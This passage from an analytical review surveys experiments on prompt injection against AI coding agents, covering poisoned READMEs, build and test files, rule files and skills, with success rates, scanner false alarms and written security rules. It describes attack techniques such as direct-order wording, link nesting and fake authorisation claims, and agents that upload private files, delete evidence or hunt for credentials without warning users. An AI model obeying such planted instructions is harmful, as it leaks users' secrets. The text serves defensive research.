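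For the same reason, readers can't rank the products by counting published attacks. Cursor appears often in this literature, perhaps partly because many researchers chose to test it. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes reports from August 2025 in which the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted secrets from two other coding agents, Devin and OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin). Even Tracebit's favourable result for Codex and Claude is hard to interpret, because Tracebit had developed the attack for Gemini CLI and an attacker would have adapted it to each target.

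The researchers also decided how the victim behaved. Tracebit's victim allows the search command, and Odson and Morris's victim has already allowed the broad one. These are reasonable guesses about ordinary users, but a demonstration can't show how many people would make the same choices.

Results also go out of date, sometimes without any visible change to the product. The AI Now Institute lists the exact versions it attacked, four of Claude Code and one of Codex, and warns that the companies may alter the systems behind them at any time. Neither 0DIN article names a version. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build on 30 November 2026 and rewrote the interface in which users manage their agents, but kept the underlying software that runs them. Odson and Morris's article therefore doesn't establish whether their README would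 still work on Grok Build.

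## The ReadSecBench study of agents, human readers and scanners

In March 2026, Kao and colleagues published the main controlled experiment on READMEs. They measured success rates, which the demonstrations lack, and tested whether people and scanning software notice the planted text.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers collected 500 READMEs from GitHub projects with at least ten stars (users star projects they like or want to find again), 100 each for Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. One annotator added a malicious step to the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others checked whether it looked plausible there. The three mostly agreed, scoring 0.82 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting collection, ReadSecBench, also includes a harmless version of every file.

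The researchers tested the attacks on Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a Linux server. For each condition in the main tests, they drew 200 of the 500 READMEs at random and ran the agent on them. They did this three times and averaged the results. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server they controlled. They counted it as a failure if the agent ignored the step, refused it, or uploaded a placeholder or a harmless file.

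An average over 600 runs has a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the samples overlapped, since any two draws of 200 from 500 files share about 80, and the planted steps followed only a few patterns. So the figures are fairly precise for this agent and these patterns, but much less informative about other attacks.

The stolen file contained personal data, not credentials. Kao and colleagues discuss credential theft but did not test it. In the link tests described below, they put the private data in a file named "report", so an agent that uploaded it because a setup guide asked for it may not have known that the contents were private.

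The names of SSH keys and `.env` files indicate that their contents are secret, which might make a model less likely to follow instructions involving them. But installers often have legitimate reasons to handle keys, which might make the model more likely to comply. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, so the 85% that news reports quote from this study is not a success rate for stealing credentials.

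### Wording, language and position

Kao and colleagues summarise their main result as a success rate of "up to 85%", which is close to the attacker's best case rather than an average over all the conditions. Of the four wordings they tested, direct orders worked best. Team requests and appeals to company policy had moderate success, while the agent tended to treat suggestions as optional and skip them, according to its logs. The researchers used direct orders in the later experiments, so those results apply to an attacker who has already found the most effective wording.

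Neither the project's programming language nor the position of the planted step in the file made much difference. The researchers also varied the planted text's share of the README from 5% to 90%, and concluded that the attack works even when that share is small. Their detailed figures are erratic. When the planted step used an ordinary application, such as an online document service, the attack succeeded in 86% of runs at the 5% level, 57% at 10%, 29% at 30% and 57% at 90%. These values are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests seven runs at each level, and chance alone could produce swings of this size. The figures support the claim that a short insertion can work, but they can't establish that length makes no difference.

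### Links and types of action

The most detailed results cover seven actions at six positions, from the README to a page five links away. Each figure in the table is the number of successes in seven trials.

| Planted step | In the README | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Share the file through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
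| Delete the file in the application | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Copy the file to a server by command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Delete a file by command | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Email the file | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove the file from the mailbox | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Four of these actions send or share data, and the other three erase the evidence. With seven trials, a single cell gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Even seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate as low as 59%.

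Uploads, shares and command-line copies together succeeded in 18 of 21 trials when the instruction was in the README, 20 with one link and 21 with two. The count then fell to 15, 12 and 10. The initial rise is probably real, because the researchers' larger tests, with 200 READMEs per sample, also found that one or two links worked better than none. In these 21 trials alone, the rise is small enough to be chance, especially since the upload and share rows are identical and may come from the same runs.

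Kao and colleagues suggest that a link or two makes the agent less cautious and that deeper nesting makes it more suspicious, but the second claim doesn't fit the table well. At four links deep, the agent still carried out 13 of 14 command-line steps but only 8 of 21 steps that used an application. A suspicious agent should have been at least as wary of the commands. The agent also can't simply have failed to reach the page, since it reached it for the commands. Perhaps the longer application tasks failed for other reasons, but seven trials per cell are too few to tell.

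The difference between email and the other routes is much clearer. The agent emailed the file in 8 of 42 trials and uploaded it in 31 of 42. In the larger tests, the agent also refused far more often when the planted step involved messaging people. The researchers infer that the model had learned to treat email as risky but not an equivalent upload.

This result weakens the paper's broader argument that obedience to documentation is built into how agents work. The same model, reading the same kind of document, mostly declined to send a private file by one route but mostly agreed to send it by another, whereas an agent that simply obeyed its documentation would have sent it by both. The difference suggests that training can teach a model to refuse a harmful setup step, although part of the gap may be due to the extra work of sending an email.

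### The advice to follow only one level of links

Kao and colleagues expect their proposed limit of one level of links to reduce the attack surface substantially without much loss of function. They did not test the limit, and their own figures give it little support.

The proposed limit would barely reduce the success rate of an attacker who adapted to it, because the attacker can choose where to put the instruction. It would block the placement where all 21 uploads, shares and copies succeeded, as well as deeper pages, where the attack was already weaker. But the attacker could still put the instruction in the README, where 18 of 21 succeeded, or one link away, where 20 of 21 did.

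A better argument for the limit is that it leaves fewer pages for an outsider to tamper with. If every page links to 20 others, an agent that follows one level of links can reach 20 pages, and following a second level adds up to 400 more. A project's maintainers could realistically check 20 pages. The limit could protect an honest project against a stranger who edits a distant page, but it would do little against an attacker who wrote the README.

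### How far the 85% applies to other models

Anthropic got a much lower figure when it tested the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against prompt injection before release. The system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes 176 tasks in coding, web browsing and email, each with an attack planted in what the model would see. Without special protection, 26% of the attacks succeeded. Additional training and classifiers that halt the model when they detect an injection reduced this to 12%.

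The gap between 26% and 85% is weak evidence that setup documents are an especially good place to plant instructions. We would expect such a gap if they were, because a step in a README looks like part of the job, whereas some of Anthropic's attacks asked for things unrelated to the user's request, such as downloading irrelevant content. But the two teams used different attacks, and Anthropic averaged over all its tasks while Kao and colleagues quoted a figure near their maximum.

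To compare models, Kao and colleagues ran a separate simulation. They built a simple agent with the LangChain and LangGraph toolkits and gave it ready-made functions, some of which would leak private data. The agent read 150 READMEs with each of four models (Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They counted an attack as successful whenever the model called one of the leaking functions, and success rates ranged from 46% to 79%.

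These rates are not comparable with the 85%. In the main experiment, the agent had to find a real file and send it over a real network, while in the simulation it only had to choose a function. The simulation should have been easier for the attacker, yet the rates were lower. The choice of models or the design of the simulated agent could explain this. The four simulated models did not include Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was used in the main experiment, so the study does not directly compare it with any other model.

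The researchers describe the simulated results as consistent across model families. Every model often complied, but some were clearly better than others at skipping the planted step. With 150 READMEs per model, a gap of 33 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers also tested four complete agent systems and report that all of them tried to follow the planted instruction every time. Only Anthropic's completed the theft, and one of the others failed because its sandbox blocked the transfer. The researchers don't say how many trials they ran for this comparison. They could not systematically test Cursor and GitHub Copilot because of restrictions on automated access, though developers are more likely to use those tools for this work than a general computer-use agent.

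According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was retired on 19 February 2026, so the study's main model was already out of service when the study appeared. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) found lower success rates with newer models, though its instructions were planted in configuration and test files.

### Readers who were checking for clarity

Fifteen people from a European university each reviewed three READMEs, which gave 45 reviews. They were 23 to 30 years old, came from computer science, electrical engineering, information systems and robotics, and had all used READMEs before. None of them identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 24 reviews, the reader reported nothing abnormal. In 18, the reader objected only to grammar or awkward phrasing, and in three the reader had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

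The researchers asked participants to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal to make the README clearer or more complete. They deliberately didn't ask anyone to look for attacks, because a warning about security would have made people more alert than they normally are when they read documentation. But a participant who noticed the upload step and thought only that it was badly worded had still done what the researchers asked.

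The choice of task can strongly affect such a result. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a code change that contained two security flaws. Those told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect the flaws than those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the two flaws. Finding a flaw in code differs from noticing a malicious sentence in a setup guide, so the factor of eight doesn't transfer directly. But the study suggests that some of the 15 readers might have caught the planted step if someone had asked them to look for it.

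The sample is also small. If 18% of such readers would notice the planted step, a group of 15 would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. Fifteen participants from one university are not enough to establish Kao and colleagues' conclusion that people can't detect these instructions in ordinary reading. The researchers acknowledge that the study needs more participants, including professional developers and security engineers, and propose testing people who know they are looking for attacks.

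The task is closest to what a developer does when skimming a README before handing the project to an agent. It is less like reviewing a proposed change, where a maintainer typically sees the new lines highlighted and can spot one that sends a local file to an outside address more easily than in the middle of a long page. It also differs from deciding whether to approve an agent's request to upload a file, because the request shows the user the action itself.

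### What the scanners flagged

Kao and colleagues also tested automatic detectors on harmless READMEs, READMEs that contained the planted step, and READMEs that linked to it. They used the 12 scanners in LLM Guard, ProtectAI's toolkit for checking the text that enters or leaves a language model. They also asked six language models, in a one-line prompt, whether the README was safe and why. The table gives the share of files that each detector flagged as unsafe.

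| Detector | Harmless | Step in the README | Step behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (LLM Guard) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode (LLM Guard) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (LLM Guard) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection (LLM Guard) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
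| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The other eight LLM Guard scanners caught none of the attacks. Several of them look for features such as toxic language, negative sentiment or mentions of competitors and would not be expected to notice a polite request to upload a file, so the failure of 12 scanners is less damning than it sounds.

Three of the remaining four flagged most of the harmless files because they look for things that such files often contain. Anonymize looks for names, email addresses and other personal details. BanCode looks for program code, which nearly every setup guide contains. BanSubstrings looks for particular words, and its list in this test included "test", "hello" and "world", which are common in programming documentation. PromptInjection was meant for attacks of this general kind, but it flagged 30% of the files in each of the three groups, so its results did not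 help identify the dangerous ones.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in scanners for skill files, which package instructions for coding agents and resemble setup guides. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. YARA, a widely used pattern-matching tool, also caught 73 but flagged 49 of the harmless skills. Adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner did not fix the problem.

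*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) traced such false alarms to the scanner treating documentation as running code. The scanner flagged example login instructions for a service as an exposed credential, and an invented key in a test file as a real leak. Pattern scanners have trouble with setup documents because these documents normally contain the commands, addresses and keys that the scanners look for.

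### Is detection unreliable?

Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of detector is reliable without an unacceptable number of false alarms. They believe the underlying problem is that no detector can tell malicious setup instructions from harmless ones by their meaning.

The conclusion is sound for the pattern scanners but too broad for the language models. GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained the planted step and none of the harmless ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well. No detector could do this if the two kinds of text were indistinguishable. The researchers write that models such as GPT-4o fail to detect most planted instructions, but their table contradicts this for instructions placed directly in the README. They also describe their one-line prompt as a minimal baseline that a more careful prompt might improve on.

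GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 90% to 30% when the malicious instruction was on a linked page, and no other language model exceeded 10%. The prompt was about the README file, and a detector given only that file had no malicious instruction to find. An agent's software could instead run the detector on every page the agent opens, including linked ones. Kao and colleagues did not test this. If the detection rate on linked pages matched the rate for READMEs, this check would do more against linked attacks than the proposed limit on link depth.

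The good results are hard to interpret because all the values in the table are multiples of 10% and the researchers don't say how many files they tested. If each detector was tested on only ten harmless files, a score of zero would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. If the researchers rounded results from a larger sample to the nearest 10%, a reported zero could be a rate of almost 5%. The planted text was also written only to persuade an agent, and an attacker could keep revising it until it evaded the detectors too.

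Newer or more capable models did not always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 30% of the direct attacks, while its predecessor caught 80%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught none and was the only language model to flag any harmless files. Anyone using a language model as a scanner would need to test that particular model on a large set of harmless files as well as on attacks.

### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

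The number of harmless files matters because poisoned READMEs are presumably rare. Suppose one README in 10,000 is poisoned, and a scanner catches 90% of the poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million READMEs, 100 are poisoned, and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless files. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 110.

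If p is the share of files that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, most alarms are false unless f is tiny too.

This is why better detection helps so little in the example. Even if the scanner caught every poisoned file, only about one in 100 alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would make about one in 12 real, and cutting it to 0.01% would make almost half of them real. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that watches computer systems for intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

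The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption for the example, and nobody has good data on the true share for READMEs. As a rough comparison, *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skill files that flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 of those were malicious. At least one file in 375 was therefore malicious, far more than in the example, and almost two thirds of the alarms were real. The scanner wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of the files. With the same false-alarm rate, 90% detection and one poisoned README in 10,000, about one alarm in 17 would be real.

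Another large scan went less well. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skill files by their text alone and flagged 2,414 (1.75%). The researchers inspected the highest-scoring files and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a network's defences. Such tools have to mention dangerous commands and places where credentials are stored. They concluded that a language model would still have to review the flagged files to separate legitimate tools from real attacks.

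Even text hidden from human readers and addressed to an AI is usually not an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found 43 attacks in such text on GitHub and 345 defensive uses, such as maintainers telling agents not to fill in a part of a form meant for people. A scanner that flagged all such text would raise at least eight false alarms for each attack.

Running a second check on the flagged files can remove most of the false alarms. If another detector with the same 90% and 1% rates examined the 10,089 alarms from the example, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would flag 81 real attacks and about 100 harmless files. It would also miss nine attacks that the first detector caught. In practice, two detectors often make mistakes on the same files, such as the legitimate security tools, so the gain would be smaller.

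Scanners often disagree, but their agreement isn't trustworthy just because it is rare. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skill files. Exactly two scanners flagged 1,629 of the files, exactly three flagged 540, and all five flagged only 33. Requiring all five to agree would produce a list short enough for a person to read, but it could leave out many real attacks.

The effect of false alarms also depends on who receives them. If a code host scanned a million READMEs with the scanner in the example, its staff would have to review about 10,000 alarms. A developer who installs 100 projects a year would see about one alarm a year, and could read the flagged step before letting the agent continue. But if one file in 10,000 is poisoned, that developer would encounter an attack about once every 100 years on average, and might well stop taking the alarms seriously before then.

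## Experiments on the coding agents of 2025 and 2026

Kao and colleagues mainly tested a general computer-use agent, whereas *Beyond the Payload* tested Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code with models from 2026. Its experiments kept the attack the same and varied the user's request, so the results show which everyday requests put secrets most at risk.

### Poisoned build and test files

The CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos) benchmark consists of 20 real open-source projects, including React, youtube-dl and the networking library axios, with five projects each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The researchers added code to each project that reads a file on the machine and sends it to an outside address. They put this code in the build configuration, which the build tool or package manager processes, for installation requests, and in a test file for all other requests. Half the runs used a less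 visible version, in which the build configuration or test file only started a script several folders down.

No README contained a planted instruction. The benchmark therefore measures a closely related attack, in which an ordinary build or test run starts the attacker's code without the model having to follow a suspicious instruction.

A run counted as a theft only if a mock server received the secret the researchers had placed on the machine. The code in the paper's appendix sends the Linux file that lists user accounts. That file is a familiar target, so agents may recognise this theft more easily than one that takes a `.env` file. GPT-4o classified the record of each run by whether the agent had warned the user. People who checked 192 of these records found the same overall alert rate.

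In the main experiment, Codex with GPT-5.4 ran once for each combination of four requests, four ways of phrasing them, three sets of added instructions, 20 projects and two placements of the code, for a total of 1,920 runs. In every run, Codex could carry out any operation without asking for permission.

| Request | Theft succeeded | Agent alerted the user | Task completed without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
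| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

Thefts were 5.3 times as common when the user asked for tests as when they asked for a bug fix (the ratio is 4.5 in the paper's text). Each row covers about 480 runs, and the confidence intervals for the four theft rates don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

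### Why Codex missed the poisoned tests

In the runs without added instructions, Codex opened the poisoned file in 86% of installations and 72% of test runs. When it opened the file, it warned the user in 36% of installations but only 11% of test runs. The researchers conclude that the agent treats build settings as something to inspect and test files as tools to use. In one installation of axios, Codex noticed a suspicious command in the package settings and warned the user before running anything. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read the poisoned test file, then repeatedly fixed errors and reran the tests without mentioning the planted code.

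Thefts during installation succeeded less often when the agent opened the poisoned file first. The paper's percentages imply that they succeeded in 37 of the 140 installations in which Codex opened the file, and in 11 of the 22 in which it did not. All 50 warnings came from the first group. The second group is small, but the difference makes sense because a build tool runs the code in its configuration whether or not the agent has read it.

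In the test runs, thefts were more common when Codex had opened the file (59 of 115) than when it had not (12 of 44). An agent that opens a test file is probably about to run it.

Codex rarely warned anyone while fixing bugs or adding features, so its low theft rates on those tasks don't show that it was more careful. The researchers suggest these tasks gave it less reason to run the poisoned file. The high theft rate for tests also matters for installation, because install assistants often run a project's tests to check that the setup worked.

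### Terse requests

The researchers also rewrote the requests in three styles based on 635 real prompts from social media screenshots. Thefts succeeded in 20.5% of runs when the request was terse and left out most details, compared with 25.8% with the standard wording. The difference is barely statistically significant.

The paper gives two conflicting explanations. In the main results, the researchers suggest that a vague request makes Codex explore the project more thoroughly and discover the poisoned file. In a later case study, they write that Codex does less. On a keyboard firmware project, it made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after the standard request, but only 37 calls and two test commands after the terse one, so it never reached the poisoned tests.

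The data suggest that terse requests prevent some thefts mainly because Codex completes fewer tasks. It completed 54.7% of tasks after terse requests, compared with 62.3% after longer ones. It opened the poisoned file about as often and warned the user slightly less often (10.6% compared with 12.7%). The share of runs that completed the task without a theft hardly changed, so being terse is not a useful precaution.

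### Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code

The researchers repeated the experiment with other agents and models, without added instructions.

| Agent and model | Theft, installing | Alert, installing | Theft, running tests | Alert, running tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 30.9% | 44.7% | 8.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 36.2% | 41.9% | 10.6% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 21.8% | 13.1% | 2.5% |
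| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 20.1% | 12.2% | 11.5% |

The theft rate changed little between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but varied widely with the software around the model. Across all four requests, thefts succeeded in 22.6% of runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex and 7.7% with the same model in OpenCode.

Claude Code had the lowest theft rate, 6.6% across all requests, but resistance to the attack may not be the reason. The paper lists it as completing none of its 610 tasks in these runs, so either it did very little or the completion check didn't work for it. An agent that stops before the build or tests begin never starts the planted code. OpenCode also completed fewer tasks than Codex (21% against 37%), but another table in the paper gives Codex 64% for the same condition, so the completion figures are doubtful.

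Another reason for caution is that Claude Code warned users less often than Codex did during installation, and at least 72% of its installation runs ended with neither a theft nor a warning. It would probably have warned users more often if it had recognised the attack in most of those runs. Bagmar and Saraf's test, in which Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught every attack, is better evidence that an agent can resist an attack by recognising it.

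### Rule files that ask for credentials

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the overall results of the rule-file attack that led Cursor to scan a whole disk for cloud credentials. The researchers' test framework, AIShellJack, contains 314 planted instructions based on MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques. They put the instructions in five rule files, which developers download to make an editor follow their coding conventions, and asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot to reorganise a project's code. Both editors ran every command without asking for approval.

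When Cursor chose the model automatically, 68.2% of the instructions for obtaining credentials succeeded (133 of 195), as did 55.6% of those for exfiltration (25 of 45). The success rate for obtaining credentials ranged from 17 of 39 in a PyTorch project to 31 of 39 in both a TypeScript project and a C++ project.

An attack counted as a success if the editor ran a command matching the planted instruction, even if the command found no key or nothing reached an attacker's server. The automatic check also accepted partial matches, but Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the successes carried out the intended action in full.

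The category also includes recording keystrokes and guessing passwords, which would be hard to justify in a setup document. Searching for stored secrets is closer to the README attack. In the TypeScript project, Cursor carried out 9 to 13 of the 14 searches, depending on the model. Copilot carried out 8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The searches for private keys succeeded in 18 of 20 tests across the five combinations of agent and model.

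Copilot with Gemini ran none of the six keystroke-recording instructions and only one of the nine for extracting the system's saved passwords. But it did search files, which suggests that models are better at spotting techniques that only an attacker would use than ones that developers also need. Programmers often search their own projects for keys, for instance to find out why a login fails.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more than the user's request. In a separate test of 20 instructions for collecting data, 15 worked when a heading presented the step as compulsory. Without the heading, none worked in one version and one worked in another. Even a request to rewrite the README led Cursor to the poisoned rule file. A rule that requires running an unrelated command before any other work is a strong warning sign.

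### Setup scripts that the agent doesn't open

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Of its 300 tasks, 13 involve a project whose harmful code runs during ordinary work. In one, the user has just cloned a data-processing project and asks the agent to follow the README step by step. The README recommends a script for installing dependencies, and the script secretly sends the project's files to an outside server. In another, the setup script gives the attacker lasting remote access.

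Claude Opus 4.5 caused the harm in 9 of the 13 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 10. Both models read the README carefully and ran the setup scripts without looking inside them. When Opus received a suspicious script as an email attachment, however, it opened the file, recognised that the code stole SSH and cloud keys, and refused to run it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models accept a professional-looking project with a good README in place of inspecting the code.

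These rates count a task as harmful if any of its three attempts caused harm, so they may overstate how often a single run does. Opus caused harm all three times in both examples above, so its 9 tasks could represent as few as 13 harmful runs out of 39 (33%) or as many as 27 (69%). Thirteen tasks are also too few for a precise estimate.

Across the wider benchmark, almost all of the Claude models' refusals came at the first step, when they saw the request and the screen. That timing is poorly suited to installations, because the initial request is innocent and the danger appears only when the agent opens a file or runs a script.

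Dividing the work among agents can also hide the danger. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet usually refused and gave it another agent's list of small steps for each one. The share of tasks in which Sonnet caused harm rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. Dividing the work made almost no difference on the 13 tasks with harmful project code, since Sonnet already failed at 10 when working alone and a team that included it failed at 11.

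### A planted line in the README

In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) planted a line in 100 open-source projects telling the agent to run a harmless script that only printed two markers. The agent was OpenCode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The user asked only for an explanation of the code, so the agent had no need to run anything.

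The agent ran the script in about 34% of 1,261 sessions when the line was at the top of the README. It opened the README in nearly 90% of those sessions, so in most failed attacks the agent read the line but didn't act on it. Instructions in AGENTS.md, which OpenCode loads automatically, had the highest success rate. For instructions in source code, the success rate fell from 38% in files two folders deep to 8.5% in files four folders deep, partly because the agent opened the deeper files less often.

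The attack worked in 44% of sessions in the simplest projects and 26.5% in those with the most complex structure. Day and colleagues therefore recommend dividing code into small modules, and argue that a model treats an instruction inside a module as code. But in this test, the instruction was always in the project's top-level README. The projects also differed in other ways, including language, and success ranged from 22% for Java to 50% for Ruby. The correlation across projects therefore doesn't establish that reorganising a project would protect anyone. Reorganising would help even less against an attacker who publishes a new project, because the attacker can choose its structure.

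### Written security rules

Three of these studies tested whether it helps for a user to tell an agent not to run unverified code. *Beyond the Payload* tested Codex with a set of ordinary productivity instructions, with and without added security rules. The rules raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. The theft rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers explain that the warning often comes too late. The agent may be following the rules, but the build tool it starts doesn't check them and runs the planted code immediately. If the agent notices the theft in the tool's output and tells the user, the run counts as both an alert and a successful theft. The warning is still useful because the user can then revoke the stolen key.

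The results for installations were more encouraging than the overall figures. The rules raised alerts from 31% to 43%, while thefts fell from 26% to 19%. The fall in thefts could be due to chance, but it fits the evidence that Codex tends to inspect build settings before using them. In bug fixes, thefts rose slightly, from 10% to 12%.

Day and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they added an AGENTS.md file with a rule against running scripts or setup helpers found in the project. The attack's success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%, with 1,000 sessions in each condition. In 17% of the sessions with the rule, the model cited the security policy in its reasoning before declining.

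This rule prohibited almost exactly the action in the planted line's instruction, and the agent could explain the code without running any scripts. An install assistant, however, often has to run a project's setup scripts, so many installations would fail if it followed the same rule strictly. The security rules in *Beyond the Payload* were combined with requests to build the project and run its tests, which probably explains much of the difference.

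Ding and colleagues tested a general instruction to identify and refuse harmful actions. They used 50 tasks of various kinds that Opus 4.5 had failed in every earlier run. With the instruction, Opus caused harm in half of the tasks, and Sonnet 4.5's rate of harm fell from 98% to 84%. Unlike a limit enforced by software, a written instruction protects a secret only if the model applies it before the harmful code starts.

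### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic has reported much lower rates for its newer models. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. An adaptive attacker revises the planted text based on how the model responds, and the test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

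Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, the model that *Beyond the Payload* tested in Claude Code. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in resistance to indirect attacks.

An adaptive attack is a harder test than the fixed instructions in most of the academic studies, so these low rates are meaningful. But the implications of the 0.41% depend on what it counts. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success (1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 0.56). If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more resistant.

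A prompt-injection success rate doesn't measure how often unattended installations lead to credential theft. In *Beyond the Payload*, the harmful code ran as part of the build or the tests, so the attacker didn't need to persuade the model. A model could reject every malicious instruction in a README and still run a poisoned package. Setup documents also give an attacker a plausible excuse for harmful instructions, and the AI Now Institute's README attack worked on Sonnet 5 even though that model had improved on average at resisting prompt injection.

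The commentary on the 5.1 models also names a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1: it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify. An attacker might exploit this by writing in a setup guide that a company's security team has approved a file transfer.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The table compares the academic experiments, including Kao and colleagues' study of READMEs.

| Study | Carrier file | Goal that counted as success | Autonomy | Agent or model | Result |
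|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues | README | A private file reaches an outside server | Automated runs | Anthropic's computer-use agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Up to 85% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Build configuration or test file | A planted secret reaches a mock server | Every operation allowed | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 24.9% installing, 45.5% running tests |
| Liu and colleagues | Coding rule file | The editor runs a matching command | Every command approved automatically | Cursor, automatic model choice | 68.2% for obtaining credentials, 55.6% for exfiltration |
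| Ding and colleagues | Project with a harmful setup script | Harm in at least one of three runs | Agent controls the desktop, up to 15 steps | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 13 tasks |
| Day and colleagues | README | The agent runs a harmless script | Permissive settings, no user present | OpenCode, gpt-oss-120b | 25.7%, or 10.2% with a written rule |

Averaging these results would mix different events. Suppose an agent searches for a key and finds it, but a firewall blocks the upload. Liu and colleagues would count the search as a success, while Kao and colleagues and *Beyond the Payload* would count the run as a failure. Ding and colleagues count a task if any of its three attempts goes wrong, so their figure is higher than a per-run rate unless all three attempts always end the same way.

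Even within a single study, the average success rate depends on the experiment's design. The four requests in *Beyond the Payload* average 23% because the researchers tested each equally often. The rate would be higher for a developer who mostly runs tests and lower for one who mostly fixes bugs. Day and colleagues' baseline of 25.7% comes from ten projects, but in another of their experiments on the same projects, the planted line succeeded in fewer than 20% of sessions at every position in the README.

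The researchers had planted the attack in every run, so these percentages are not the chance that a particular user will lose a key. If one project in 10,000 were poisoned and the attack worked a quarter of the time, one installation in 40,000 would end in a theft.

Comparisons within a study are more useful, because the attack and the definition of success stay the same. GPT-5.4 had different theft rates in Codex and OpenCode. Claude 4 Sonnet followed 69.1% of the planted instructions in Cursor but 52.2% in Copilot on the same project. Choosing an install assistant by its model alone would therefore miss much of the difference in risk.

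## Cases found outside the laboratory

These experiments can't show whether criminals use the technique, and evidence from outside the laboratory varies in strength. A malicious document proves that someone wrote an attack, but an agent may never have read it. A record of an agent obeying the document proves that the attack can work on a real user's machine, although the theft may have been blocked. Confirming a theft requires evidence that a credential left the machine and that an agent following the document caused it. Most of the published cases are documents that nobody has linked to a victim.

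### Malicious documents in circulation

Many of these documents come from ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills used by the AI agent OpenClaw. When an agent installs a skill, the skill's main file becomes part of the agent's instructions.

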